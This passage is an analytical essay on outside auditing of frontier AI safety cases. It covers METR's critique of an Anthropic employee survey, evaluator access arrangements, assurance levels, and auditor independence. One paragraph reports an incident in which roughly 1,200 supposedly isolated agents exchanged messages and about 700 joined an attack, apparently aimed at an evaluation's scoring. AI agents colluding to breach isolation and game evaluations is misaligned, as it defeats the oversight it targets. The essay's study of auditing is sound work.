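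Reviewers might also have lost some understanding of the system. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers do some of this analysis even when the developer has already done it, because doing it helps them understand the system better. They also advise reviewers to list the hazards themselves before looking at the developer's list, so that it doesn't bias them.

### What the reviewers asked developers to provide

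The review ends with a long list of requests. Many are for records that a developer should already have:

- the exact version of the model and of any software that monitors it
- the prompts, tools, settings and pass marks used in each evaluation
- representative logs, including failures and near misses
- evidence that the safety controls were in operation

A generator could attach these records to the relevant claims and flag results from outdated versions. Generation would probably help outside reviewers most with this work, since finding and matching the records takes time but little judgement.

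Reviewers also ask developers to explain which decision the case supports, how they chose each pass mark, why a test is a good guide to real use, which part of the argument they trust least, and what evidence would overturn the conclusion. A tool can leave a space for each answer, but someone has to write it. If a language model fills the space with a plausible reason for a pass mark that the developer chose arbitrarily, the reviewer is worse off than if the space were blank.

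Barrett and colleagues accept that developers must keep some evidence secret. They ask developers to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. In a generated safety case, a box could read "test report withheld; available to auditors on request". Public readers would then know that the claim depended on something they couldn't see.

Reviewers would ideally run the evaluations independently and change the prompts or conditions. A safety case generated from old logs can't replace this. If all the logged tests used one style of prompt, a reviewer needs access to the model to test another.

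### A survey of sixteen employees

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had more access when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Its models already scored so well on most of its autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

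The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives enough detail to reconstruct the answers:

| Answer | At first | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a 50% chance | 11 | 15 |
| Some other answer | 5 | 0 |
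| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted the five people in the second row and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected to counting a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

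A generator that counted the final answers could have exposed this fault. It would have reported 15 people below 50% and one with no direct answer, without rounding this up to "none". But somebody would have had to enter the follow-up answers as data. Anthropic contacted people through direct messages, and METR saw only summaries of those conversations.

Correcting the count would not fix the survey's more serious problems. The lowest answer available was "less than a 50% chance", so all 16 employees could have put the chance at 49% and produced the result Anthropic wanted. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage. An automatic rule such as "supported if every answer is below 50%" would have marked the claim as supported without revealing the problem.

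Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers suggested a higher risk. Asking them to reconsider could lower the estimate, but nobody asked the other 11 whether they had been too confident. This is like repeating only the tests that a drone failed. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it noted that the survey's title and wording might also have encouraged answers that made the model look less capable. An evidence store that kept both columns of the table would at least let a reviewer ask why four answers changed.

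Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the possibility that models greatly speed up AI research by running all the experiments while people still choose the overall direction. The updated review lists seven remaining issues, four significant and three minor. All of them concern the quality of the analysis rather than missing or badly presented information, the kind of problem a generator is best at fixing.

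METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests of the model and on months of use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. A safety case can therefore be inadequate even if its top claim is true. A generator connected only to Anthropic's records would not have had this outside evidence, which was better than the survey.

### What METR could see and what it left unchecked

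For this review, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR also drew on material from its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of that report and answers to more than two dozen questions. That earlier review found the evidence generally clear. Anthropic has shared unpublished material with METR since at least October 2025, when METR saw drafts with and without the redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

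METR used its access to private records to find the missing answer, which a reader of the public report could not have done. It didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to keep some of the evidence private. It also didn't look deeply into whether AI research is a good early indicator of automation in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

The review took nine weeks from the first private document to publication. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it requested no redactions. METR said it wanted future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a review.

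METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a step in that direction, because the participating companies had no right to approve it. METR still warned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Reviewers with employee-level access

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what a company and an evaluator know about the company's systems. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It wants evaluators to see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

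Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

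Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR is at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at this level and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the second level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

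METR's *Updates* lists reviews, published on 20 October and 5 November, of two other sections of the August report, on misalignment and automated research. It also lists two exercises of about three weeks each, in which outsiders tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. Such exercises can provide evidence that isn't in any archive, because reviewers create new situations and watch how the controls respond.

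Reviewers with more access also have more to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results, and to leave something important unread.

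METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives an idea of how much material outside reviewers may have to read. Its report, published on 26 August, examines the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Reading the messages and files at one a minute would take nearly 1,200 hours, or about five weeks for a team of six.

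A tool could help with much of this. If the records include each agent's identity and actions, a query can count how many agents took part and put their messages in order. METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scoring worked, and less in stealing the answers. Queries like these can't establish a motive, so someone has to read enough of the agents' reasoning to form an explanation, then look for messages that don't fit it.

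A tool that selects messages for people to read can miss important ones. Auditors could read a random sample of the messages it leaves out, but this would probably miss a single decisive message, as with sampled training steps.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

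At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company provides and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation. AAL-1 matches best practice at the start of 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

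In the practice-network example, an auditor at a low audit level might see only the 200 reported runs, while one with more access could find the 30 missing runs. At the highest level, the auditor would also have to rule out unlogged runs. A generated safety case could look the same at every level, so it should state the audit level next to its conclusion.

The proposal calls for access to the model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. The extent of access would depend on the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors might work on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's new access at Anthropic includes some of these features and seems closer to AAL-2 than its earlier reviews were, although METR still has no access to the model's architecture.

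Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise information too secret for the auditors to see. The auditors could then ask about documents they would otherwise know nothing about, but they would depend on the summary being accurate. They could first test the summariser on documents they were allowed to read, including some with unfavourable results planted in them.

Generating safety cases from evidence fits well with other parts of Brundage and colleagues' proposal. They want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible where possible. They also want conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Comparing the hashes of the tested and deployed models would do part of this.

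However, they want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking only those the company selected. An auditor who receives a finished generated case starts with the developer's patterns, queries and thresholds already accepted. It would be better to also give the auditor direct access to the evidence store, so that they could write their own query for failed or cancelled tests and compare the results with the developer's case.

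Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, and might benefit if developers adopted it. Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote the DeepMind review, also contributed. Much of the published advice on auditing therefore comes from people who do it or hope to. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

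### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to finish quickly and avoid trouble. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to want fast reviews because they are under intense commercial pressure to release products. A generated safety case could make this problem worse. If every box contains a record and every link works, an auditor on a fixed fee can justify stopping there. Looking for hazards nobody recorded would take longer, and the auditor might lose the next contract by doing it.

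The usual reply is that companies already pay for financial audits, security tests and product testing, and that rules can limit the conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend making auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body could check the auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation, much as the US accounting oversight board supervises the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors.

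METR says it refuses payment for its risk assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It does accept free access to models from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Even an unpaid reviewer needs the company's permission to see its records. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that experts worry about the companies choosing their own reviewers.

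I think the reply is stronger on payment than on selection. A developer can influence a review by choosing who does it, which documents they see and when they see them, even if it doesn't pay them. Fixed minimum terms for access and publication would reduce this influence. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary, so it gives auditors no right to insist on such terms.

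A tool that matched test results to model versions in an hour instead of a week could give auditors more time to question the choice of tests, so a faster audit isn't necessarily worse. The existing reviews don't show whether auditors would use the time this way or simply finish earlier. Barrett and colleagues reported four person-months of work, and METR's review took nine weeks, but neither team timed auditors with and without a generated case or counted the errors that each group missed. The two figures also can't be compared with each other, because one measures effort and the other elapsed time.

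The 20 doubts about DeepMind's argument could be a starting point for such a comparison. Researchers could give new reviewers the original paper, with or without a generated version of the case, and record how long the reviewers took to find each doubt. They would have to exclude anyone who had read the published review. They would also need independent experts to judge any new objections, because the list contains only doubts that DeepMind and one team of six people thought of.
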